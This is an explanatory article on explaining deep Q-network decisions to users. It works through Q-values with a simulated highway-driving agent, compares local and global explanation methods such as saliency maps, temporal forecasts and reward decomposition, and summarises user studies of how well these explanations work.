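# Explaining reinforcement learning agents' decisions to users: local and global explanations, and rewards split into named parts

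## How a DQN chooses an action, and what a user may want explained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. Researchers have applied it to games, robots and driving, mostly using neural networks. An agent built this way can perform well even when its developers cannot explain why it chose a particular action. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to provide these explanations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) traces much of the recent interest to a programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the research agency of the US military.

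Researchers in this area often study the deep Q-network, or DQN, which is convenient because it computes a number for each available action and takes the action with the highest number.

### States, actions and rewards

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents to drive a simulated car on a highway with several lanes. At each step the agent receives a state, here an array of 25 numbers that represents the car's situation. It then picks one of five actions: move a lane left, move a lane right, go faster, go slower, or carry on as before. The rule it uses to pick an action in each state is called its policy. The simulation responds with a new state and a numerical reward. One agent, named Fast and Furious, earned 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for moving to the right-most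 lane. It lost 3 if it crashed, and the crash ended the run, so it could earn nothing more.

Such a problem is formally called a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The discount factor sets how much later rewards count. For example, with γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later counts as 8.1. The agent starts out knowing neither the probabilities nor the reward function. It observes only the states and rewards it encounters as it drives.

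### The Q-value

An action can pay well at once and badly afterwards, so the agent needs a measure that takes in both. That measure is the Q-value: the discounted sum of future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. If r₁ is the reward for the action itself and r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards that follow it,

Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

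where E stands for the average over everything that might happen, weighted by its probability.

Suppose the Fast and Furious car is in the second lane from the left of four, close behind a slow lorry. The situation is invented, but the rewards are the ones above; γ is 0.9, and the run stops after three steps. If the car moves left, its policy next speeds it up past the lorry and then brings it back to the second lane. The rewards are 5, 8 and 5, and the Q-value of moving left is

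5 + 0.9 × 8 + 0.81 × 5 = 16.25.

If the car goes faster instead, it earns 8 immediately. But half the time it hits the lorry on the next step, for a reward of −3 and the end of the run. The other half of the time it slips out to the left for 5 and then speeds up for 8. The Q-value of going faster is

8 + ½(0.9 × −3) + ½(0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 8) = 12.14.

Going faster has the larger immediate reward, but moving left has the highest Q-value in that state, which makes it the greedy action.

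### How a DQN learns its Q-values

Nobody can do this arithmetic for a real agent, since it would mean knowing every future in advance. Q-learning, the older method on which the DQN rests, gets round the difficulty by looking one step ahead and trusting its own estimate for the rest. Once the car has moved left, the best action is to speed up, with a Q-value of 8 + 0.9 × 5 = 12.5. The reward for moving left plus the discounted value of that best next action is 5 + 0.9 × 12.5, which comes to 16.25 again. In general the one-step estimate is

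r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. In its simplest form Q-learning keeps a table with an entry for every pair of state and action, and after each step shifts one entry part of the way towards this target. If the table holds 14 for moving left and the learning rate is 0.1, one update raises the entry to 14.225. Early targets are poor because the estimates inside them are poor, but with enough experience the errors shrink.

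A table of Q-values needs a row for every state. If each of the 25 numbers in the highway state could take only ten values, the table would have 10²⁵ rows. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a neural network and trained it on seven Atari video games. The network's input was the last four screens, shrunk and converted to greyscale, because a single screen does not show everything that matters about the situation. The network output a Q-value for every action in a single pass, with between 4 and 18 actions depending on the game.

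During training the agent mostly takes the greedy action but sometimes takes a random one, to learn about moves it would otherwise never try. It stores each step (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay memory. Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million frames. At every step the training program draws a small random batch from the memory, 32 steps in their case, computes the target for each, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared gap between the target and the current Q-value. If a step ended the run, its target is just the reward. The batch is random because successive frames are nearly alike, and a network trained on them in order could swing from one way of acting to another.

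The target includes the network's own output, so each adjustment to the network also changes the target. The version of the DQN that Septon and colleagues describe therefore uses a second copy of the network, called the target network, to calculate the maximum in the formula. Its weights stay fixed for a set number of steps, and then the program replaces them with the main network's current weights.

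The 2013 agent outperformed earlier methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. Because scores differ greatly between games, the researchers replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1 during training. A user would therefore be mistaken to read the agent's Q-values as expected game scores.

After training, the agent stops making random moves. The network computes a Q-value for each action in the current state, and the agent takes the greedy action, which is the one with the highest Q-value. In the highway example, the agent moves left because that action's Q-value, 16.25, is higher than 12.14 and the values of the other three actions.

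### Two ways to sort explanations

A passenger who asks why the car moved left just then needs a local explanation, which covers one decision in one state. An engineer who asks how the car generally behaves behind slow traffic needs a global explanation, which covers behaviour across many states. Explanations also differ in where they come from. A built-in explanation, often called "intrinsic" in the literature, uses quantities the agent itself uses to choose an action. A post-hoc explanation comes from a method added to the agent after training.

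The two distinctions give four combinations, three of which are easy to illustrate for a DQN. One example of a local, post-hoc explanation is a saliency map, which marks the parts of the input that most affect the network's output. One way to make it is to blur the screen one patch at a time and measure how much the output changes. A local, built-in explanation is possible if the agent learns a separate value for each named type of reward and adds these values up to choose an action, because a chart can then show the numbers it added.

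For a global, post-hoc explanation, a researcher can select a few revealing clips of the agent at work, or train a simpler model to imitate it. VIPER, a method that Milani and colleagues describe, fits decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions ending in an action, to the choices of an existing network. It samples most heavily the states where a bad action would do the most harm. A person can follow the tree from top to bottom, but the tree only imitates the network, so where the two disagree, it doesn't explain the network's decision.

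A DQN hardly ever offers a global, built-in explanation. In a small problem, the Q-learning table is such an explanation, and *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) gives it as a simple example of a policy a user can understand just by looking. A DQN has the same kind of Q-values, but it spreads the rule that produces them over the weights of a network, where nobody can read it. The difficulty comes from neural networks, not from reinforcement learning as a whole. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and lists 54 works on policies that are readable in themselves, such as rules, trees and equations, against 34 on readable imitations of opaque policies. But someone who already has a trained DQN would have to replace it to get a policy that is readable in itself.

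These categories are useful but a little rough. Saulières reports that the field has no agreed classification, and a readable tree, which he counts as an explanation of the whole policy, also explains each single choice made with it. Some questions fall between local and global. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) imagine a music recommender that works well except that it plays the same song, *The Final Countdown*, for a tenth of all requests. Explaining one of those choices wouldn't help, since the song is a reasonable pick each time. Explaining the entire policy would make the fault hard to find among everything the system does properly. They propose that the user define a number for how strongly a policy shows the unwanted pattern, and then ask why that number is high. Existing work mostly explains either single actions or whole policies. Pooling three earlier surveys, they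 count 105 papers on explaining actions and 192 on explaining policies.

### Who asks, and for what

Developers want explanations because something has gone wrong or might. For *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten practitioners who regularly use explanation tools. One described a self-driving vehicle that kept colliding with other cars in roundabouts. The explanations suggested that it mistook the roundabout for an intersection and could not find the traffic lights, so the team built a separate module for roundabouts. The fault was a global pattern, visible over many drives, but the team traced its cause through local explanations of particular moments. Another practitioner said that when a capable agent makes a move that looks irrational, an engineer cannot easily tell whether it is a blunder or a good decision too sophisticated to recognise.

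An operator has to decide, often quickly, whether to rely on the agent. One of the practitioners gave the example of a car that holds its speed while a pedestrian crosses the road ahead. The driver needs a local explanation in time to act, showing whether the car has calculated that no collision is possible or has failed to detect the pedestrian. Before the drive, a global explanation of where the agent tends to fail would be more useful to the driver, and an explanation of a single decision can't provide that.

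*Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) distinguishes the end user from the "data subject", a term that includes anyone the outcome directly affects. A pedestrian near a self-driving car, for example, did not choose the system and may encounter it only once. The pedestrian would naturally ask a local, contrastive question, such as why the car did not brake. Regulators and auditors may ask on the public's behalf, and they are more likely to want evidence about how the system generally behaves.

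*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), an interview study of machine learning in general, found that local explanations went mostly to engineers and data scientists checking models before release, and seldom to end users. A format that suits an engineer may not suit a driver. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) give the example of an explanation designed for debugging, which will help a researcher but will not help end users judge how far to trust the agent.

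### Testing what a user has understood

An explanation succeeds only if it changes what the person who asked for it understands. Psychologists call a person's understanding of how a system works a mental model, and *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) applied the term to users of AI. For example, a driver who believes that the highway agent always prefers the right-hand lane has a mental model of it, though that model is wrong for the Fast and Furious agent.

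Researchers cannot observe a user's mental model of an agent directly, so they usually ask the user to describe the agent or predict what it will do. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) did both with an agent that played a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, participants said which object they thought the agent would attack, and only then saw its choice and any explanation. At the end, they described the agent's method in writing. The researchers scored these descriptions with a rubric that gave a quarter of the marks for each of four basic ideas, such as that the agent maximises its score. They also added small amounts for subtler points and deducted marks for errors.

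Prediction tasks are easy to mark, but they can overstate how well a user understands the agent. Someone who answers "faster" every time will do well on an agent that mostly speeds up. *How to Answer Why* (2020) adds that a count of correct predictions does not reveal which mistaken belief led to the wrong ones. Users' descriptions of the agent can reveal it, but marking them is slow and partly subjective. Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method because the results can differ. In an earlier experiment they cite, people could run a simulated industrial process well while understanding it poorly or even wrongly.

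Predicting the next action also leaves out the agent's goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested how well explanations help users identify it. They trained four DQNs to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One earned reward for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for staying alive, while the fourth lost reward for every moment it survived. A hundred participants saw explanations of the agents' decisions and picked the goal from the list of four, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Participants were right 53.0 per cent of the time with a video of the agent's behaviour in a similar situation from its training, 34.9 per cent with a summary of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps, 28.7 per cent with a sentence stating its next action, and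 22.5 per cent with a saliency map. Most of the reward summary's advantage over guessing came from the fourth agent, the only one whose expected rewards were negative.

The participants also rated how well they understood each type of explanation and how easy it was to identify the goals. Neither rating correlated with how often they were right.

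## Why a single Q-value does not tell the user the reason for a choice

In the highway example, the agent moved left because that action's Q-value, 16.25, was higher than the alternative's, 12.14. This answer is correct, but a passenger who asked why would want to know what moving left was expected to gain or avoid. The Q-values of a DQN trained on a scalar reward don't show this, because a scalar reward adds all its sources into one number.

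### Two cars with the same Q-values

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the example of an agent that swerves in a racing game. It may have swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid hitting an obstacle, and its Q-values don't show which. Some invented numbers make the problem clear. Suppose the car earns reward for reaching the goal and loses reward for crashing. In a certain state, its Q-value is 6 for swerving and 4 for going straight. Each Q-value is the sum of a goal part and a crash part, and the parts could be those of case A or those of case B:

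| | Goal | Crash | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: swerve | 10 | −4 | 6 |
| Case A: straight | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Case B: swerve | 7 | −1 | 6 |
| Case B: straight | 9 | −5 | 4 |

In case A, swerving gains 5 more from the goal but has an expected loss from crashes that is 3 higher, so the car swerves to reach the goal. In case B, swerving gains 2 less from the goal but loses 4 less to crashes, so the car swerves to avoid a crash. Swerving's Q-value is 2 higher in both cases. A passenger who took the higher Q-value to mean that swerving was safer would be right in case B but wrong in case A.

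The parts of a sum cannot be recovered from the total. Two numbers that add up to 6 could be 10 and −4, or 7 and −1. Knowing that the goal part is never negative and the crash part never positive doesn't help much, because infinitely many pairs remain. A user therefore cannot tell case A from case B by inspecting the two output values. More types of reward leave even more room for error. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward is a sum of more than ten types, including kills, deaths and net worth.

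### The parts are gone before learning begins

The network never receives the separate types of reward, because the simulation adds them up and passes on only the total. The replay memory stores that one number for each step. If the car earns 3 for progress and loses 1 for scraping a barrier in the same step, the memory stores a 2. The training program then compares one target with one output.

Two versions of the simulation could split each step's reward differently but always give the same total. If a developer trained a DQN on each, with the same starting weights and the same random numbers, the two networks would end up with identical weights.

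Many DQNs also lose the size of each reward. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and noted that this could harm performance because the agent cannot tell large rewards from small ones. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) gives the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where the change hides the difference between eating a ghost, worth at least 100 points, and eating a pellet, worth 25. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers the change acceptable in many Atari experiments, but warns that it can hide important trade-offs in applications such as healthcare.

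Some of the information hidden by the addition can be recovered. Someone who knows the exact Q-values for every state and the probability of each next state can calculate the total reward for each step by subtracting the discounted value of what follows from the Q-value. In the highway example, moving left had a Q-value of 16.25 and the best action after it had 12.5, so the reward for moving left was 16.25 − 0.9 × 12.5 = 5. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that this works in general, with one exception. If an action can lead to several next states with different rewards, the Q-values determine only the average of those rewards.

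But this calculation recovers only the total reward. If the lane change had earned 6 for progress and lost 1 for cutting in front of another car, the total would still be 5. A developer could sometimes guess the source of a reward from its size, since a −3 on the highway points to a crash, but not when a single step combines several kinds of reward. A real DQN's Q-values are also only approximate, and its users seldom know the probabilities.

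### Timing and chance

A Q-value also adds together rewards that arrive at different times. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate this with a drone that can fly up or down. If it flies up, it reaches a treasure chest worth 4 after four steps. If it flies down, it collects four coins worth 1 each, after one, two, three and four steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are

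up: 0.95⁴ × 4 = 3.26

down: 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ = 3.52.

The drone flies down. Both routes give a total reward of 4, and the drone prefers the coins only because it can reach three of them sooner than the treasure. A user who saw only the Q-values might well conclude that the lower route had more to collect. The Q-value combines the individual rewards into one number, and a user cannot recover them from it. Towers and colleagues therefore change the network to predict the reward at each future step separately, a method they call temporal reward decomposition.

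A Q-value also doesn't show how much chance is involved, because it is an average. If the treasure were worth 8 and the drone had an even chance of reaching it after four steps, the Q-value of flying up would still be 3.26. The user might care a great deal about the difference between a certain 4 and an even chance of 8, but an agent that maximises the average treats them as equal.

The Q-value also leaves out which states the agent expects to pass through. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), Yau, Russell and Hadfield imagine an agent that chooses between two branches. On each branch, the better of two final moves earns a reward of 2 and the worse earns 1. With no discounting, both branches are worth 2, so a starting value of 2 doesn't show which branch the agent expects to take. They conclude that nobody can explain an agent's intended outcomes after training if several policies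 are equally good.

Their example supports the slightly narrower claim that nobody can read the agent's path from a single Q-value. A user with a simulator could see the path by running the agent. But as Yau and colleagues point out, a simulation shows what would happen now, while the Q-values reflect the experience the agent learned from, and the two can differ. They trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past experience. It overestimated its chance of going bust if it drew a card, so it stopped drawing too early. Simulated hands would show the real chance of going bust, rather than the estimate the agent acted on.

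### What the Q-values do show

A user can still learn from the Q-values of a scalar DQN how the agent ranks its actions and by what margin. Suppose the car in the swerve example can also brake, and that braking has a Q-value of −10 because a lorry is close behind. The agent ranks swerving first, going straight second and braking third, and the Q-values of the best two actions differ by 2.

Q-values also give a rough measure of how much is at stake in a state. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) lists two versions from earlier research. One subtracts the worst Q-value from the best, which here gives 6 − (−10) = 16. The other subtracts the average Q-value, here 0, from the best, which gives 6. It is useful to know when the margin is small but the stake is large, as it is here. By the agent's estimate, going straight would be only slightly worse than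 the chosen action, but braking would be much worse. Someone supervising several cars could use the stake to decide which of them to watch.

The margin is an amount of discounted reward, so it can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward would double the ideal Q-values and raise the margin from 2 to 4 without changing the best action in any state. The margin also does not measure confidence, since an agent can favor a bad action by a wide margin. Each Q-value assumes that the agent returns to its usual policy after the action, so the −10 is the value of braking once, not of continuing to brake. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that measures of this kind can be low in a critical situation or high in a harmless one, and that they don't indicate how often this happens.

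So the user can conclude that the agent expects 2 more units of reward from swerving, but not that swerving is safer or faster, or that the agent has noticed the obstacle at all.

People probably also get little from such numbers. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues asked 81 people to predict whether an agent would go up or down on its way to a green square. Some of the coloured shapes on the routes were dangerous, and the participants had to work out which. After each prediction, one group read the agent's average Q-value for each route, for example 9.84 for up and 9.66 for down. Another read a sentence that named the danger, for example that the route down passed near the dangerous blue obstacles. A further group saw only the correct answer.

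The researchers arranged for everyone's first prediction to be wrong and counted the next two. Of the 21 people who saw Q-values, 14 got both right, compared with 18 of the 21 who read the sentence and 11 of the 20 who had no explanation. In groups this small, the only statistically significant difference was between the sentence and no explanation. By participants' own accounts of their reasoning, only 28 per cent of the Q-value group used the kind of information their explanation contained, against 71 per cent of those who read the sentence. The Q-value group relied heavily on what they had seen the agent do before, and also cited the position of the goal.

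A named cause also helps people see what they could change. Alabdulkarim and colleagues describe a robot that takes a long route because it has learned to avoid some stairs. An owner who knows this can block off the stairs, but one who knows only that the short route has a lower Q-value has nothing obvious to change.

### Whether the hidden layers contain the reasons

The argument so far has been about the Q-values the network outputs. One could object that a network can hardly estimate these well without recognising goals and obstacles, so the causes of its choice must be somewhere in its hidden layers. The objection is fair, and recent experiments give it some support.

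Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent had a network that estimates future reward and trained on a scalar reward, though it was not a DQN. It earned 1 the first time it managed each of 22 achievements, and gained or lost 0.1 as its health changed. One achievement is to collect a diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe. The researchers edited states to add or remove the diamond and the pickaxe without changing anything else. In 95.6 per cent of the states they tested, the estimate was highest when both were present. If the network had only learned to associate diamonds with reward, a diamond would have raised its estimate with or without the pickaxe.

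Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They found that the agent's internal activity encoded where it would later walk and which way it would push the boxes. By altering that activity, they could steer the agent onto a different plan.

So training on a scalar reward can produce a network that represents causes, but these researchers had to decide in advance what to look for and then build a method to find it. Naderi and colleagues needed a game whose states they could edit piece by piece, and a prediction of which edited state should have the highest value. Bush and colleagues picked two concepts by hand, used 3,000 games to train small classifiers to detect them, and then intervened in the network to check that the concepts affected its behaviour.

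Their findings were also about the game, which is different from a breakdown of the estimate into types of reward. If a developer deleted the obstacle in case B, the Q-value of going straight would probably rise, which would be good evidence that the obstacle mattered. But the rise need not equal the 5 that the agent expected to lose in crashes, because on a clear road the car might drive differently afterwards and collect a different goal reward.

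Training also doesn't require the network to represent the cause that a user would name. It only pushes each Q-value towards its target, so the network can use any pattern that predicts the total reward. The Crafter network, for example, usually gave lower estimates when the agent was carrying more tools and materials. Each achievement gives a reward only once, so a full inventory is a sign that few rewards are left. A user might expect higher estimates instead, since tools are useful.

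Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, is a clearer example. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the paddle's height shows roughly how high the ball is. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe how agents learn to rely on the opponent's paddle, and conclude that such agents often choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), a DQN that easily beat its opponent could not return the ball once the researchers hid the opponent. Most people watching the original game would have said the agent moved up because the ball was going up. A saliency map would not have revealed their mistake, because it marked the ball as well as both paddles.

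## Explanations added to a scalar-reward DQN after training

A developer who already has a trained DQN will usually want to explain it without retraining it. Post-hoc methods do this using the network's Q-values for any state, new play by the agent, any surviving records of its past play, or a combination of these. They cannot extract a breakdown by reward type from the Q-values, but a developer who can record the reward types now can estimate one.

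### Saliency maps

A saliency map needs only the network and one state. A program removes or blurs one part of the input at a time, such as a patch of an Atari screen or a piece on a chessboard, and colours that part by how much the Q-values change.

The simplest way to score a part of the input is to remove it and measure how far the Q-value of the greedy action falls. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) object that this marks anything that makes the whole situation better or worse, even if it has no bearing on the choice. Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), gives a part a high score only if removing it makes the chosen action less attractive relative to the others (specificity) and barely changes how the other actions compare with one another (relevance).

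For specificity, SARFA turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1. If â is the greedy action in state s, its share is

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a)

where the sum runs over all actions. If s′ is the same state with one part removed, the loss of share is Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â). For relevance, SARFA computes the shares of the other actions among themselves, before and after the removal. It measures how far the two sets differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 when they are identical, and converts this to a similarity K = 1/(1 + D). The score is the harmonic mean

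S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

which is low if either K or Δp is low.

In the earlier swerve example, the car had an obstacle ahead and a lorry close behind. Suppose a developer deletes three objects from the state in turn: the obstacle, a bonus further on that the car can reach whatever it does now, and the lorry. The scores below use invented Q-values for the altered states.

| Object deleted | Swerve | Straight | Brake | Fall in Q-value of swerving | SARFA score |
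|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | −10 | | |
| Obstacle | 6 | 9 | −10 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Bonus | 3 | 1 | −13 | 3 | 0 |
| Lorry | 6 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.13 |

The simple measure marks only the bonus, which has nothing to do with the choice, and misses the obstacle. SARFA marks the obstacle but gives the lorry a low score, because deleting the lorry mainly changes the value of braking. That suits a passenger who asks why the car swerved instead of going straight, but not one who asks why it did not brake, since the lorry is the only reason it didn't.

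SARFA's scores also depend on the units of reward. Dividing every reward by 100 would not change the best actions, but it would bring the shares close together and lower the obstacle's score from 0.91 to 0.01.

Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 chess players of intermediate strength, who tried to solve 15 puzzles. The players solved 57 per cent of the puzzles with no map and 72 per cent with a SARFA map. Maps from two older methods lowered the figure to 41 and 25 per cent. The maps explained the moves of Stockfish, a strong chess program, so a good map hinted at the right move. The result is evidence that SARFA marks pieces a chess player would find relevant, but it doesn't show that the players understood how Stockfish chose its moves.

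Puri and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. It only removes things, so it cannot show that an empty square mattered. Some removals produce impossible states, such as Pong without a paddle, for which the network's output may mean little. It also removes only one part at a time, so if two cars block the same lane, deleting either leaves the lane blocked, and the map may mark neither.

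A more serious problem is what people conclude from the maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims were proposed explanations of what the agent had learned, but only three of the 46 had any further experimental support. The researchers then tested three such explanations by changing the game and making new maps.

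The first came from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. The map was bright around a tunnel through the wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim the ball through tunnels. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the wall moves sideways. Atrey and colleagues moved the wall and found that the tunnel was less salient when it was on the left and more salient when it was on the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern. A general habit of aiming at tunnels would not explain why the brightness depended on the tunnel's position.

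The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The score on the screen was often as salient as the player's character, so the agent might have been using it as a guide. The researchers reset the displayed score, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. These changes hurt the agent's performance to different degrees, but the score's saliency followed almost the same pattern each time, so a user could not have told from the saliency map which change would do the most harm. The last test checked whether enemies became more salient as they approached the player, as they had seemed to. Over 1,000 frames, their saliency was at best very weakly linked to distance, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on it.

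These agents were trained with A2C, which trains a policy directly alongside an estimate of future reward, instead of with DQN. The tests also did not include SARFA. But someone who sees a bright area and concludes that the agent is aiming at the tunnel makes the same inference whichever network or saliency map is used. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form a hypothesis, which the developer then tests by altering the game. The Pong experiment in which researchers hid the opponent was a test of this kind.

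### Forecasts of each future reward

A saliency map concerns the present state and leaves out what the agent expects to happen next. Temporal reward decomposition, which Towers and colleagues illustrated with the drone choosing between coins and treasure, adds a forecast. It replaces the single Q-value for each action with a list of N + 1 numbers:

q(s, a) = (E[r₁], γE[r₂], …, γᴺ⁻¹E[r_N], rest)

The first N entries are the discounted rewards the agent expects at each of the next N steps. The last entry, "rest", is the expected discounted sum of all later rewards. The entries add up to the ordinary Q-value because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. The agent still takes the action with the highest total.

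The network needs a new training target to learn the list. Towers and colleagues first added up the entries and applied the usual DQN loss to the total, but the entries did not converge to the right values. Many lists have the same total, and the usual loss does not distinguish between them. Their loss therefore compares the predicted and target lists entry by entry. The target's first entry is the reward the agent has just received. The other entries come from the list for the best action in the next state, discounted once more and moved one place along, because a reward two steps away from the next state is three steps away from the present one. The last two entries of the next state's list are merged to keep the length the same.

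The highway example from the beginning shows the shift with N = 2 and γ = 0.9. After the car has moved left, its best action is to speed up for 8 and then change lanes for 5, so the list for that action is (8, 4.5, 0). The reward for moving left was 5. The target for moving left is

(5, 0.9 × 8, 0.9 × (4.5 + 0)) = (5, 7.2, 4.05)

which adds up to the familiar 16.25. The training program minimises the squared gaps between these three numbers and the network's own three outputs.

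Towers and colleagues used publicly available DQNs for Atari games as teachers and trained new networks with the longer output as students. Each student first learned from its teacher's stored experience for a million steps, then played the game itself for another four million. An extra term in the loss pulled its choice of actions towards the teacher's. With N = 25, one set of students scored higher than their teachers in Breakout (399 against 387), Space Invaders (1,444 against 1,324) and Ms. Pac-Man (2,756 against 2,433). Training was about 10 per cent slower than for an ordinary DQN.

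A developer can plot the resulting forecast as a bar for each future step. In one Space Invaders state, the forecast showed a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often the agent can shoot. The nearest rewards were sharp peaks, while the distant ones spread over several steps because their timing was less certain. Comparing the forecasts for two actions can be more informative. In the submarine game Seaquest, the forecast reward came sooner for firing than for waiting, but after that the two forecasts were the same. The agent would lose little by waiting, since it would probably fire a moment later.

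However, the forecast comes from the student. In the doctoral thesis *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025), the student can either replace the original DQN or explain it. If it replaces the DQN, the explanation is built in, because the student chooses actions by adding up the numbers in the chart. If it only explains the DQN, the two networks may disagree, particularly where two actions have nearly equal Q-values. The forecast also combines all rewards beyond the first N steps, which is a drawback in games where rewards are rare. Developers can see further ahead by making each entry cover several steps, but they lose the exact timing. The entries don't show what each reward is for, so a peak at step 12 could be a dot or a ghost.

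### Clips of similar situations

A user may find it easier to watch the agent than to read its forecasts. The thesis proposes explaining a state by finding a similar one in a record of the agent's past play and showing the user what happened next.

To compare screens, Towers runs each recorded one through the agent's network, takes the activity of a hidden layer and compresses it to a few numbers. The program does the same for the new screen, finds the recorded screen with the closest numbers, and plays the 50 frames that followed it as a five-second video. It can search again, leaving out the frames around the first match, to show a second possible future. The method needs no retraining, reward types or knowledge of the game.

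The method assumes that the agent will behave in the new state as it did in the similar one. A fixed policy makes this plausible, but two states that the network represents similarly can differ in a detail that matters. If the record includes play from early in training, the clip may show behavior the agent no longer has. The search compares screens but not actions, so a clip can begin with a different action from the one the user asked about. A clip also doesn't show what the agent would have gained by acting differently.

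In a first survey, participants compared a video explanation, made by this method or one of two others, with an explanation from one of two saliency methods. They preferred the video 83.3 per cent of the time, but the survey did not measure what they learned.

### Values for each reward type under the frozen policy

If the developer can identify the type of each reward, they can divide a forecast of future reward into named parts. They freeze the trained DQN and estimate how much reward of each type its policy will collect.

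Suppose the reward at every step is a sum of parts r_c, one for each type c. Let π be the frozen policy, which takes the DQN's greedy action in every state. The component value for type c is the discounted sum of that type alone:

Q_c(s, a) = E[r₁,c + γr₂,c + γ²r₃,c + …]

Taking out the first reward leaves γ times a sum of the same form that begins at the next state s′. There the agent takes the action π(s′), so the rest of the sum is the component value of that action:

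Q_c(s, a) = E[r_c + γQ_c(s′, π(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for one reward type. Adding up the equations for all types gives the ordinary Bellman equation for the frozen policy, so the component values add up to the policy's true Q-value. The frozen DQN supplies the same next action for every type, so the equation contains no maximum over the component values.

The highway example works out exactly. The Fast and Furious car earns 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and loses 3 in a crash. Sorting the terms of the original sums by type gives

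| | Speeding up | Changing lanes | Crashing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move left | 7.20 | 9.05 | 0 | 16.25 |
| Go faster | 11.24 | 2.25 | −1.35 | 12.14 |
| Difference | −4.04 | 6.80 | 1.35 | 4.11 |

Moving left loses some reward for speed but gains more for changing lanes. The risk of a crash affects the margin by more than the 1.35 in the crash column, because a crash also ends the run, and the rewards the car then misses lower the other two columns. If the car could never hit the lorry, going faster would be worth 8 + 4.5 + 6.48 = 18.98 and would be the better action.

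For a real agent, the developer trains a second network to predict the component values, using the right-hand side of the equation as its target. An ordinary DQN's replay memory holds only total rewards, so the developer has to run the agent again and log each part of the reward, or recalculate the parts from stored states if the reward code is available. The data must also include some actions the agent would normally reject. Otherwise the second network has no data on going faster in this state, and its values for that action are unreliable.

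Values of this kind are general value functions, in which any measurable signal can replace the reward. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) learned them for policies they had already trained and then held fixed, and split the forecasts by time as well as by reward type. In Taxi, a small grid world where a cab picks up and delivers a passenger, they trained a separate explainer for each kind of event and checked its forecasts against the true values.

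The method in *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) needs no second network. A language model rewrites the code of the reward function so that it returns named parts, and a second language model checks the result. The system then simulates the fixed policy from the state in question and records how much of each part arrives at each step. Their agent, which controlled two pumps that fill four connected water tanks, was not a DQN, but the same procedure would work for one. The procedure requires a simulator, which Kim and colleagues concede may not exist for a real plant. A single simulated run also would not show how likely each outcome is. In the highway example, it would show either a crash or no crash, but not that the two are equally likely.

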